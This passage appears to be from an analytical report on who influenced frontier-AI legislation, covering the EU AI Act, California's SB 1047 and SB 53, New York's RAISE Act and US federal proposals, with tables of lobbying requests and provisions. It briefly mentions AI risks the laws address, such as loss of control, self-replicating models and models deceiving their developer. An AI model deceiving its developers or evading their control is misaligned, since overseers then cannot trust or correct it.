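| An independent AI Office | July 2023 | Adopted in part; the office belongs to the Commission |
| Regular checks on customers | July 2023 | Absent |
| The same duties for all general-purpose AI | July 2023 | Rejected |

The institute got three of the eight requests in full and two in part. Its biggest loss was independent assessment. Jeff Alstott of RAND had also recommended this, but the White House left it out of the US order. The two levels in the final Act were not the institute's idea, because Brakel and Uuk had opposed separate rules for foundation models. They thought developers might change how they sold a system to escape the stricter rules.

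NEWS.am, relaying a Politico article, reported that most people in Brussels still thought the institute had been effective, and that it had influenced some of the most controversial parts of the Act. Others credit the institute with this influence, which fits its visible activity better than its record on independent assessment.

### Who else wanted the models covered

Digital rights groups supported covering general-purpose models in the Act before ChatGPT was released. In October 2022 the Future of Life Institute published a letter in which ten civil society organizations, including EDRi and Access Now, asked for duties on developers (Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022)). The institute may have helped bring them together, but these groups work on privacy and discrimination, so they had their own reasons to want developers held responsible.

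A statement from April 2023 is better evidence that different groups reached the same position independently, because the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, organized it. In *General Purpose AI Poses Serious Risks, Should Not Be Excluded*, Kak and Myers West (2023) led a group of experts who asked the EU not to exempt general-purpose AI. The group included Timnit Gebru, one of the best-known critics of longtermism. Another 57 people and institutions signed the statement. That December, Stanford CRFM (2023), a research center on foundation models, listed the AI Now Institute and the Future of Life Institute among groups "across the ideological spectrum" that wanted requirements for these models.

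ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022 made general-purpose AI an urgent issue for only some of the legislators. The Council adopted its position on December 6 but had finished the text in November, so ChatGPT cannot explain why governments chose to cover general-purpose AI. They also postponed the hard part by leaving the Commission to adapt the duties later, as Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reported.

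The effect on Parliament was larger. Its negotiators had set the subject aside in December 2022, but by March 2023 they were proposing to treat systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Parliament dropped that idea in the position it adopted in June, which would instead have required developers of foundation models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy.

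Because the idea had so many supporters, the Act would probably have covered general-purpose models in some form without the longtermist movement (a rough estimate is 85% to 95%). The Future of Life Institute's strongest claim to influence is from the spring of 2022, when it offered finished legal text on a subject that few legislators yet cared about. Even then, it was supporting an idea that Voss and ALLAI had already put forward.

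### The compute threshold

The institute did not propose a compute threshold in any of its papers from 2022 and 2023. The Future Society, a nonprofit whose worries about cutting-edge models resemble the movement's, proposed one on September 27, 2023. Its *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023) set out three levels of duties. The lightest would apply to more than 400 companies offering generative AI and the heaviest to about ten developers of the most advanced models. Regulators would use training compute to estimate the generality of a model's abilities until they had a better measure.

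Three weeks later the Spanish government, which then chaired the Council, circulated a similar plan in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It proposed extra duties for "very capable" models, including tests by approved outsiders and independent audits. A model would count as very capable if its training compute passed a threshold, which officials would revise as they developed better tools. The developer could contest this classification. The note attributed the use of compute only to unnamed "researchers".

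This match is more informative than a shared interest in safety testing, because the Spanish government had other options. Its note also discussed the amount of training data and the number of high-risk applications built on a model. Google (2023) argued that any extra tier should depend on tests of what a model can do, "not compute, user number or training data".

But the third category in the Spanish plan, systems with 10,000 registered business users or 45 million end users, has no counterpart in The Future Society's summary. The dates also leave some doubt. Microsoft was already responding to the tiered plan on October 13, four days before it became public, so at least one lobbyist had heard of it. The Future Society could have heard of it too, but only from an early source, because its blueprint came out a week before the Spanish government began consulting other governments.

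The idea was also circulating in Washington, where Alstott had suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations to the US Senate eight days before the blueprint appeared. All of these proposals could have drawn on the same research, some of it by Open Philanthropy grantees such as GovAI. If so, The Future Society had little influence of its own, and the movement's earlier research grants had more.

Without the research and lobbying of longtermist-funded groups, the chance of a compute threshold in the final Act was perhaps 35% to 60%. Many other organizations, including Mozilla Foundation, wanted stricter rules for stronger models, but they did not necessarily want to sort models by compute. Legislators under pressure to finish might still have chosen compute, because developers know the figure before training ends and regulators can put it in a law as a single number.

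It is unclear who chose 10^25. The Spanish plan had suggested a level matching the best models expected in 2024 and 2025. The final figure was low enough to include GPT-4, which was then the only system above it, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, later urged governments at an AI summit in South Korea to adopt 10^25, but it was citing the EU's law, so its recommendation is not evidence of where the number came from.

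The threshold is also not the only test, because the Act lets the Commission add models below it using criteria such as the number of business users. Pinsent Masons reported that the Commission's AI Office has since called training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and said it was looking for alternatives.

### Where "systemic risk" came from

The final Act applies its stricter duties to models with "systemic risk". The movement's groups also used this phrase, which critics could read as a euphemism for catastrophe. In July 2023 Brakel and Uuk asked for assessments of "systemic risks to society as a whole, including democracy and the rule of law". Three months later, the Spanish plan mentioned systemic risks to life, public health and democratic processes.

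Both drew on the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, which requires platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU to assess systemic risks. Brakel and Uuk cited that law as their precedent. The Spanish government used the same user figure and modeled its approved testers on the law's "trusted flaggers", who report illegal content. Officials who had just finished one digital law would naturally reuse its vocabulary in the next, so the shared phrase is very weak evidence of influence. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the December deal, also considers the Digital Services Act's role in the new rules.

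The list of dangers behind the phrase is closer to the movement's concerns. An explanatory passage in the final Act mentions biological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, problems of control, and models that copy themselves, as well as bias and disinformation. The passage attributes the list to "international approaches", and its wording on tool use and self-replication is very close to the commitments that AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. This part of the text therefore probably came from Washington and the companies, and any longtermist influence on it was probably as indirect as in the US order.

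The Act does not mention human extinction, the longtermist movement's most distinctive concern, and reflects it only in a reference to problems of control. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had raised extinction in her State of the Union address in September 2023, a few months after the Center for AI Safety's statement. CEPS, a Brussels think tank critical of longtermism, expressed relief that legislators had left it out (CEPS 2024).

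### Company lobbying

Most of the meetings that EU lawmakers and senior officials held on AI were with business. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* counted 277 meetings on AI that members of Parliament registered in 2023, 185 of them with companies and trade associations. Senior Commission officials held 97, of which 84 were with business, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes.

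The Observatory is a campaign group that wants to limit corporate lobbying, so it has an interest in reporting large numbers. It published its raw figures and method, which reveal two weaknesses. The press release describes the parliamentary meetings as being about the AI Act, but the count includes any meeting whose description mentioned AI. The data on Parliament also stop on October 12, before the hardest bargaining. The Observatory later gave a lower figure for the Commission, 78% for 2023.

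The count does not list longtermist-funded organizations separately. Most would presumably fall under civil society, which had only about a tenth of the parliamentary meetings, so they are unlikely to have outdone the companies through access alone.

But meetings did not reliably get companies the rules they wanted. Of the 277 parliamentary meetings, 225 took place before the June vote, and March was the busiest month, with 67. Parliament then adopted much more specific duties than the Council had.

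The Observatory nevertheless treats the June text as a success for the companies, because Parliament had dropped the idea of applying high-risk rules to all general-purpose AI. Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts*, a summary of documents that TIME obtained, reaches a similar conclusion about OpenAI. In 2022 the company repeatedly told officials that its general-purpose systems should not count as high-risk and encouraged a separate category for foundation models. Parliament's text met both requests.

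The June text was milder than the negotiators' plan in March but stricter than the Council's position in December, so whether the companies won depends on which of the two it is compared with. OpenAI got what it wanted, but that doesn't show it influenced the outcome. Voss had objected that the high-risk label would cover many harmless activities, and the term "foundation model" came from researchers at Stanford.

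The evidence that companies influenced the Council in 2022 is somewhat better. Google criticized the French draft in July, and several industry groups objected in September. That month the Czech government, which had taken over as chair, replaced immediate duties with duties to be set later. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* attributes the delay to industry lobbying. The timing supports this for Google's objections. But a US government paper backing the companies came only in October, and a joint letter signed by Microsoft in November, so these at most helped to keep the delay in place. Governments that disagreed among themselves also had reason to postpone the decision.

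### The retreat in late 2023

On November 10, 2023, negotiations stalled when France, Germany and Italy refused to accept stricter rules for foundation models (Bareis 2023). The three governments signed a joint paper ten days later, according to ITPro's *European AI startups risk being "regulated out of existence"*. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, while Parliament wanted legal duties for every developer of foundation models, according to the German AI Association (2023). Taylor Wessing (2023) reported that the Commission then offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall.

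The most detailed reconstruction of this retreat is Zijian Wang's *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University. It uses process tracing to compare drafts, company papers, meeting records and press reports from June 2022 to December 2023. Wang finds that large American companies lobbied intensively but failed to prevent Parliament's strict text. European start-ups such as Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany then succeeded by working through their own governments, because they had better access and more credibility there and could argue that Europe needed its own AI industry.

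Mistral had only three registered meetings with members of Parliament in 2023, but its lobbyist, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister. Aleph Alpha met German ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November, according to the Corporate Europe Observatory. A count of meetings in Brussels would therefore have missed the lobbying that probably mattered most. The three governments may also have wanted a domestic AI industry without prompting, in which case the start-ups were lobbying for a position that ministers already favored.

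Wang's thesis does not test the influence of longtermist-funded organizations. Its table of the main participants lists EU institutions, governments and companies, but no civil society groups. The thesis can explain why the rules became weaker, but not who proposed the compute threshold.

Negotiators deleted most of the binding duties that Parliament had proposed for every developer, such as checks on fundamental rights. They kept basic duties on documentation and copyright, along with the stricter tier for the largest models. The part of the law closest to the movement's concerns therefore survived better than the part closest to those of digital rights groups.

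The record gives little support to the idea that longtermists crowded out existing harms, as critics feared in Washington. Brakel and Uuk had backed Parliament's broad duties and wanted to extend them to more systems. The pressure to confine the rules to the most advanced models came from companies. In its October paper, Microsoft asked the EU to focus "only on the most capable category of models". A threshold that only GPT-4 exceeded left European start-ups almost unaffected, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final Act "perfectly manageable for us".

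Industry would have preferred no tier. About thirty digital industry organizations argued in November that nobody could measure whether a model was "high-impact", according to Agence Europe's *Thirty organisations insist on need to base approach to legislation* (2023). But if there had to be binding rules, a narrow tier would cost most companies the least. Safety groups and start-ups could therefore both accept a high threshold, though for opposite reasons.

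### The Code of Practice and enforcement

The Act states developers' duties only in general terms. The Commission appointed independent experts to write a Code of Practice that explains how to meet them. The experts included Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who is from GovAI, a longtermist-funded organization. Anderljung's formal role in the drafting was more direct than any part the longtermist movement is recorded as having in the earlier negotiations.

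The final Code appeared in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk, whose developers must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also consider other risks, including those to fundamental rights, but discrimination is not among the four. This gives the critics' worry about priorities more basis than it had in 2023. Weapons and cyberattacks would probably have been on any such list. The movement's strongest claim to influence is the inclusion of loss of control, although the Act had already mentioned it.

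Companies influenced the Code as well. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* argues that large technology companies weakened the text. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper and refused to sign the final version. The Future Society was not satisfied either, and published five recommendations for improving the third draft.

The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Since then it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and restrict their sale. It can also fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In April 2026 governments were still negotiating how to divide responsibility between the AI Office and national authorities for products that a developer builds on its own model (Council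 of the EU, 2026).

These powers let the AI Office decide which risks to pursue first, so its staff's views matter. In *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote that many officials in the office's safety unit have links to effective altruism and that a focus on catastrophe was gaining ground over an older tradition centered on human rights. AlgorithmWatch, a digital rights group that sided with the Future of Life Institute on transparency in 2022, objects to this focus and argues that nobody should treat superintelligence as inevitable.

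The links Bertuzzi describes may be institutional or merely a matter of shared belief. They may also be partly a result of the law, because the unit's task affects who applies to work there. Once the Act required somebody to oversee systemic risk, people who had studied catastrophic risks from AI were obvious candidates.

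## California's and New York's laws on frontier AI models

California's legislature publishes the names of some of the groups that helped write its AI bills, while in Washington and Brussels outsiders mostly have to infer who was involved. In California, a bill's author is the legislator who introduces it, and its sponsors are usually outside groups that proposed the bill or helped draft it, and then campaign for it.

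In 2024 the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers to guard against catastrophes caused by frontier models. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

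### Sponsors and funders

| Bill | Lead legislators | Outside sponsors in official records | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Scott Wiener | Center for AI Safety Action Fund; Economic Security California Action; Encode Justice | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| SB 53 | Scott Wiener | Encode; Economic Security California Action; Secure AI Project | Signed, September 2025 |
| RAISE Act | Alex Bores, Andrew Gounardes | None listed | Signed, December 2025; amended, March 2026 |

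The California entries come from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) and the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). *SB 53* lists the outside groups under "Source". Neither document names the groups' funders. The clearest tie to longtermist money is Open Philanthropy's 2022 grant to the Center for AI Safety itself rather than its advocacy arm. The official records do not show whether Encode or the Secure AI Project is longtermist-funded.

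The sponsors of SB 1047 and SB 53 in California overlapped more than the sponsor lists show. Nathan Calvin worked on SB 1047 as senior policy counsel at the Action Fund and later became general counsel of Encode. An event notice on Encode's website calls him "a central figure" behind SB 53, though speakers often supply such descriptions themselves.

Economic Security California Action seems to have had other priorities. When Newsom signed SB 53, the group's affiliate, the Economic Security Project (2025), described the law first as creating CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, and then as setting safety rules.

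SB 53's registered supporters included the Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, as well as the state's labor federation, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and the University of California. One official list includes Encode three times under slightly different names, so counting supporters is a poor measure of who was behind the bill.

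In New York, a bill's "sponsors" are legislators. The New York State Assembly's *A06453 Summary* lists Bores and 17 other members. Outside groups may have helped write the RAISE Act as well, but New York's records would not show it.

### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The bill would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It would also have required outside audits and made developers report safety incidents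 within 72 hours.

Under the bill, developers would not have needed a license from the state to release a model, but the attorney general could have sued them. According to Carnegie Endowment (2024), remedies under the amended bill included damages, injunctions and, in limited circumstances, civil penalties.

Several of SB 1047's numbers came from Biden's executive order: the threshold of 10^26 operations, and the figures for computing power and networking speed in its definition of a computing cluster. A drafter working independently would be very unlikely to choose all three. Wiener also said that the bill drew heavily on the order, according to Wikipedia's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. If RAND supplied the order's figure of 10^26, it influenced California's bill through the order, even if no one at RAND contacted the state's lawmakers.

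### Anthropic's requests

Wiener softened the bill on August 15, 2024. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin attributed the changes to conversations with companies, academics and open-source developers. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic (2024) had sent the legislature a list of changes it wanted before it would support the bill. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with what followed.

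| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| No new division to regulate frontier models | Mostly met | Met |
| No uniform pricing rules for models and computing | Met | Met |
| Developers publish their safety plans | Met | Met |
| After a catastrophe, the plan's quality affects liability | Met | Not met |
| No identity checks on customers of computing clusters | Not met | Met |
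| 15 days to report incidents, instead of 72 hours | Not met | Met |
| Whistleblower rules cover employees but not contractors | Met in part | Met |

SB 1047 met about four of the seven requests. In an August letter to Newsom, Anthropic similarly described the amended bill as "halfway" between the original and its own proposal. The company told him that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain. Other companies were less favorable. Google and Meta expressed concerns about the bill, and OpenAI said the federal government should regulate AI, according to ThePrint.

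SB 53 met six of the seven requests. Anthropic's letter predates both final texts, so the company cannot have copied its requests from them, and Calvin confirmed that industry's views had led to amendments. This is better evidence of influence than resemblance alone. But much of the industry wanted a weaker bill, so Anthropic does not deserve all the credit for these changes. The fifteen-day limit is also not very distinctive, because the EU AI Act, which the Assembly committee names as one of SB 53's inspirations, sets the same limit for serious incidents involving high-risk systems.

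Liability is the exception. Anthropic had called shared liability after a catastrophe the core of its proposal. It warned Newsom that if companies only had to publish their plans, a company with a weak plan would face nothing worse than public disapproval. SB 53 has no liability rule, so it requires less of companies here than Anthropic had offered to accept. The companies that opposed SB 1047 outright, and the governor who vetoed it, better explain why the law has no such rule.

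### The veto and the governor's experts

Newsom's veto message criticized SB 1047 for "focusing only on the most expensive and large-scale models," arguing that smaller ones could be just as dangerous. Yet SB 53, which he signed, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and places most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The second bill's lighter burden on companies is therefore probably a better explanation for its success than any change that addressed his stated objection.

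Newsom also wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", and he asked a group of experts to advise on how to regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group. The group's final report, in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose risks and safeguards, report incidents and submit to independent evaluation. It also suggested wider protection for whistleblowers.

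Until then SB 53 had been a small bill that protected whistleblowers and planned for CalCompute, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)*. In July Wiener added safety plans and incident reports. Encode (2025) announced that these amendments would codify the experts' recommendations. That may be true, but Encode had a strong reason to say so, because it was sponsoring the bill and needed the signature of the governor who had appointed the experts.

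Newsom convened the experts after vetoing SB 1047, which already contained most of what they recommended, so they were not a wholly independent source. Their agreement shows that people outside the movement found the ideas sensible, but without SB 1047 there would probably have been no report.

Despite the report, legislators removed or weakened provisions that companies disliked. In September 2025 they removed a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030, even though the experts had stressed independent evaluation. The Assembly committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists this among more than a dozen changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Other changes cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed the attorney general's power to redefine which developers the law covers.

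Another amendment raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Three trade associations objected, quoting the experts' caution against thresholds based on a developer's size. The associations argued that small developers such as China's DeepSeek could also build dangerous models. They still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further, so the industry did not get everything it wanted.

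### Which provisions survived

The table shows what became of SB 1047's main provisions.

| Provision of SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | Most likely source of what survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for catastrophes | Fell | Absent | |
| Shutdown capability | Fell | Absent | |
| Outside audits | Fell; developers describe how they use outside testers | Same as SB 53 | |
| Published safety frameworks | Survived | Survived, in more detail | Company practice |
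| Incident reports | Survived, within 15 days | Survived, within 72 hours | The sponsors; California's longer deadline probably came from industry |
| Whistleblower protection | Survived for employees who work on safety risks | Absent | The sponsors |

Company practice is the most likely source of the requirement to publish safety frameworks. By the time legislators debated SB 1047, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such frameworks, and 16 companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish theirs. Senator Scott Wiener's office said SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". The June 2024 version of SB 1047 required developers to send their safety plans to a new state agency. Anthropic suggested that developers publish the plans instead, and Wiener then amended the bill to require this.

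Crediting the frameworks to industry alone could understate the movement's influence, since it may still have shaped them through the companies. Anthropic says that its policy was the first in the industry, and Moskovitz was one of the company's early investors. The sponsors turned the frameworks from promises that companies could abandon into a legal duty.

The sponsors have a stronger claim to credit for incident reporting, which SB 1047 would have required a year before the experts recommended it. The committee's 2024 analysis does not mention any companies already doing something similar. The experts' support probably helped get the requirement into SB 53, but bargaining with industry weakened it. SB 53 covers deaths, injuries and some cases of a model deceiving its developer. SB 1047 would also have covered many near misses, such as the theft of a model that had not yet hurt anybody.

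Both SB 1047 and SB 53 included whistleblower protections months before the experts' final report, which again suggests that the protections came from Wiener and the sponsors. Employees of the AI companies had also asked for similar protections. The committee's analysis of SB 1047 opens with a June 2024 letter in which current and former staff at AI companies warned that the companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. SB 53 originally protected contractors too, but the September amendments removed them, a change Anthropic had requested for SB 1047.

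### How New York's bill became California's

The RAISE Act started out much closer to SB 1047. Bores wrote in a memo that AI companies should have a safety plan, let a third party review it, disclose major security incidents, and not fire employees who flag risks, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). SB 1047 included all four.

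The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed by legislators in June 2025, defines a safety incident partly as "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of a model's weights. SB 1047 listed the same six events in the same order. The New York bill's fines are $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, which equal SB 1047's penalties of 10% and 30% for a model that cost $100 million.

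The matching text cannot be a coincidence, so the drafters in New York must have worked from SB 1047 or from a shared template. It shows that SB 1047 affected lawmaking in another state after Newsom vetoed it. Encode lists the RAISE Act among its victories on its website, but the matching text does not show that Encode lobbied for it in Albany, because the drafters could have copied a public bill without meeting its sponsors.

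Legislators removed the outside audits and the whistleblower protection from the RAISE Act before passing it. Bores's office said existing labor law covered most of the conduct that the whistleblower protection addressed. The bill still prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Then, in December 2025, Hochul proposed replacing the entire text of the RAISE Act with a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53, people who had seen her changes told Axios (*N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025). Dayen noted in The American Prospect that Tech:NYC, an industry association, had recently asked for a bill more like California's. The association and Ron Conway, an investor who opposed the RAISE Act, had also held fundraisers for Hochul.

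Supporters of the bill had also held a fundraiser for Hochul, so donations alone do not explain her choice. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reported that she said she wanted a "unified benchmark" for the two states. That is a plausible motive for a governor whose state competes with California for technology companies, but Tech:NYC wanted the same thing.

Legislators won some provisions back before Hochul signed the bill on December 19. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, including those they reasonably believe have happened. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) adds that developers must describe "in detail" how they "handle" risks, whereas California's law requires them to describe how they "approach" risks. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*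 (2025) also lists fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations and a new state office funded by fees on developers.

The most important provision dropped from the original text was the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. The final text also leaves out smaller models trained to imitate a frontier model, which the original would have covered if they cost more than $5 million to train. According to The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the final law measured support.

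### Sponsorship and authorship

The California records are the most direct evidence in any of these cases that groups close to the movement helped write AI policy. Because the bill's sponsors are officially listed, there is less doubt about their role than about RAND's role in Biden's order, for which RAND's drafts are unpublished. Calvin publicly explained SB 1047's amendments clause by clause, which suggests he was close to the drafting. The sponsors also returned with a second bill after the veto.

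Sponsorship does not show who wrote each clause, or whether the groups took the idea to Wiener or he asked for their help. He had his own interest in the subject and worked partly from Biden's order. Sponsors also cannot vote on a bill or veto it. The provisions on liability, shutdown capability and mandatory audits, and the ban on unsafe releases, were all gone by the time a governor signed. They were the only ones that would have forced companies to do much more than they had already promised.

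The sponsors and legislators therefore had the most influence over whether there was a bill and what it covered, while governors and companies had the most influence over how strict it was. Encode can fairly claim SB 53 as a victory, but the law is not the policy the sponsors originally wanted. Some critics cite the sponsors as proof that the movement dictates policy, but the loss of so many of its main demands is evidence against that claim.

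#### Whether a law would have passed anyway

An older copy of the Wikipedia article on SB 1047 cites a poll in which 77% of Californians supported requiring companies to test AI models for safety risks. A sponsor of the bill conducted the poll, so its wording may have encouraged agreement. Even if the figure is right, public support did not prevent the veto, and it cannot explain why incident reporting requirements stayed in the legislation while audit requirements were dropped.

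States also passed many other AI laws. In 2025 legislators introduced well over 1,000 AI bills and enacted more than 100, according to MultiState. New York enacted ten, including the RAISE Act. The others covered subjects such as companion chatbots, sexual deepfakes, rent-setting algorithms and advertisements with synthetic performers. California passed four AI transparency bills in less than a month, according to DeepLearning.AI's *The U.S.'s biggest state by population and economy passed four AI transparency bills*.

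This activity shows that the two states would have regulated AI without the movement, but it does not suggest that they would have regulated catastrophic risk. Most of these laws addressed harms that voters had already seen. Models that might help to kill 50 people or evade their developer's control were an unfamiliar subject, which somebody had to put on the agenda.

California would have had perhaps a 15% to 35% chance of having a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models by the end of 2025 without groups close to the movement. This rough estimate takes into account Wiener's own interest, the example of Biden's order and companies' promises. The chance might have risen to between 35% and 60% by the end of 2026, because AI's growing ability to carry out cyberattacks had by then alarmed even officials who opposed regulation.

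Even with the sponsors' campaign, a law was not certain to pass, as the veto of SB 1047 shows. If the campaign raised the chance of a law by the end of 2025 from 25% to 60%, it accounted for a little more than half of that 60%. The estimate for New York depends heavily on the one for California, because Bores's bill at first resembled SB 1047 and in its final form resembled SB 53.

#### Whether the laws protect large companies

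Neither law gives established developers much protection from new competitors. A start-up that trains a very large model but earns less than $500 million a year has only the lighter duties, such as writing a short report on each new model and reporting serious incidents. The trade associations complained that SB 53 was too lenient on small developers, whereas the usual worry about regulatory capture is that rules will burden small firms and protect large ones.

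Anthropic had a commercial reason to support SB 53. It wrote in its letter to the committee that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and other developers already followed, and argued that without a law, companies might cut back their safety programs to compete. A company that already pays for such a program gains if its rivals must pay for one too. The public may also benefit, so the company's gain alone does not show capture.

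### The laws in late 2026

SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. The first public summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until January 2027, so there is little evidence yet about whether the law has made models safer. Starting that month, California's technology department must also advise legislators each year on whether to change the definition of a frontier model. The Assembly committee thought more efficient training might let developers build dangerous models with too few computing operations to be covered by the law.

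New York enacted Hochul's agreed changes on March 27, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Illinois has since gone further than either state. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in 2026, is the first state law to require outside audits. It also includes New York's 72-hour deadline and protection for whistleblowers, and it takes effect on the same day as the RAISE Act. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, according to an NBC Chicago report on Encode's website.

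That support suggests that the sponsors may not have lost the argument over audits for good. The companies may have changed their minds, or they may have found audits easier to accept once two large states already required published plans. In the second case, SB 53 had an effect beyond its modest requirements. An anonymous source quoted in Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* had feared instead that a law meant as a floor for AI regulation would "suddenly become the ceiling".

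The federal government could still override all three laws. Axios reported in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) that President Trump signed an order against state AI laws a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. Attempts to get Congress to bar such laws failed in 2025, including one to add a moratorium to the annual defense bill. In 2026, Encode, Public Citizen and other groups gathered more than 3,800 signatures urging Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, not to cosponsor a new bill to override state AI laws.

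Both California and New York prepared for a federal standard by letting state officials accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules that are at least equivalent to the state's own. Some people have suggested modeling a national law on SB 53. If Congress adopted its terms and barred states from adding to them, the sponsors' ideas would apply nationwide, but Illinois could lose its audit requirement.

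## US federal measures rejected or adopted from 2023 to 2026

States wrote their own laws on frontier AI partly because Congress passed none. In 2023 the longtermist movement had unusually good access in Washington through Horizon's fellows and RAND, but its boldest federal proposals failed. After January 2025 it had few allies in the executive branch, and by September 2026 Trump officials were attacking effective altruism by name. Even so, the administration adopted several measures that longtermist-funded organizations had asked for.

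### A pause and a license

The Future of Life Institute published an open letter on March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, who was already setting up his own AI company. No major laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium.

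A demand as large as the letter's call for a pause can make milder proposals look reasonable or make its supporters easy to dismiss. Senator Richard Blumenthal ruled out a pause but later proposed licensing, which fits the first possibility. But he had heard Sam Altman of OpenAI ask for licensing in May 2023, so the letter may not have influenced him.

Licensing had better prospects. In September 2023 Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework in which an independent body would license the developers of advanced general-purpose models. Jeff Alstott of RAND, a longtermist-funded organization, had been showing congressional staff a licensing plan since the spring. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also supported some form of licensing, but Congress did not adopt it.

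The four senators who ran the Senate's AI forums, three of whom had hosted Horizon fellows, published a roadmap in May 2024. They asked for at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research. They also asked committees to work out when the government should require tests before a model's release, an idea that could have come from a fellow or from almost anyone who attended the forums. They did not recommend licensing, although some critics feared that donors had placed fellows in these offices to obtain it.

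The bill's failure does not show that the movement was weak compared with the companies, since most bills fail regardless of who supports them and this one failed despite Altman's support. The contrast with Biden's executive order is more informative, because Alstott's ideas advanced furthest where a few officials could act without a vote and made no progress when they needed majorities in both chambers.

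### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group founded in 2023, wrote the most ambitious federal proposal. Its model bill, published in April 2024, would have created an agency to sort AI systems into four tiers of concern. The initial thresholds were 10^24 training operations for the second tier and 10^26 for the third, and developers of systems in the higher tiers would have needed permits. The agency would also have tracked large collections of AI chips and could have halted dangerous work in an emergency. No member of Congress introduced the bill.

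The center closed in 2025 for lack of money after Open Philanthropy declined to fund it. Its executive director then published a series of essays accusing the movement's funders of a bias toward research. He estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and that many good proposals had nobody to draft them as legislation or take them to Congress.

He blamed the grantmakers' backgrounds. He reviewed the public biographies of grantmakers at Open Philanthropy and four other funders and found 15 people who had mainly done research and one who clearly had experience in political advocacy. After giving partial credit for unclear cases, he put the ratio of research to advocacy backgrounds at 19 to 5. He also complained that funders used no written scoring criteria, so a grantee could not know how many meetings with officials or edits to a bill would count as success.

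The director had an obvious stake in the argument, and he chose the weights behind the 19-to-5 ratio. Even the starker count of 15 to 1 is evidence only that funders lacked political experience, not that they were wrong about his organization.

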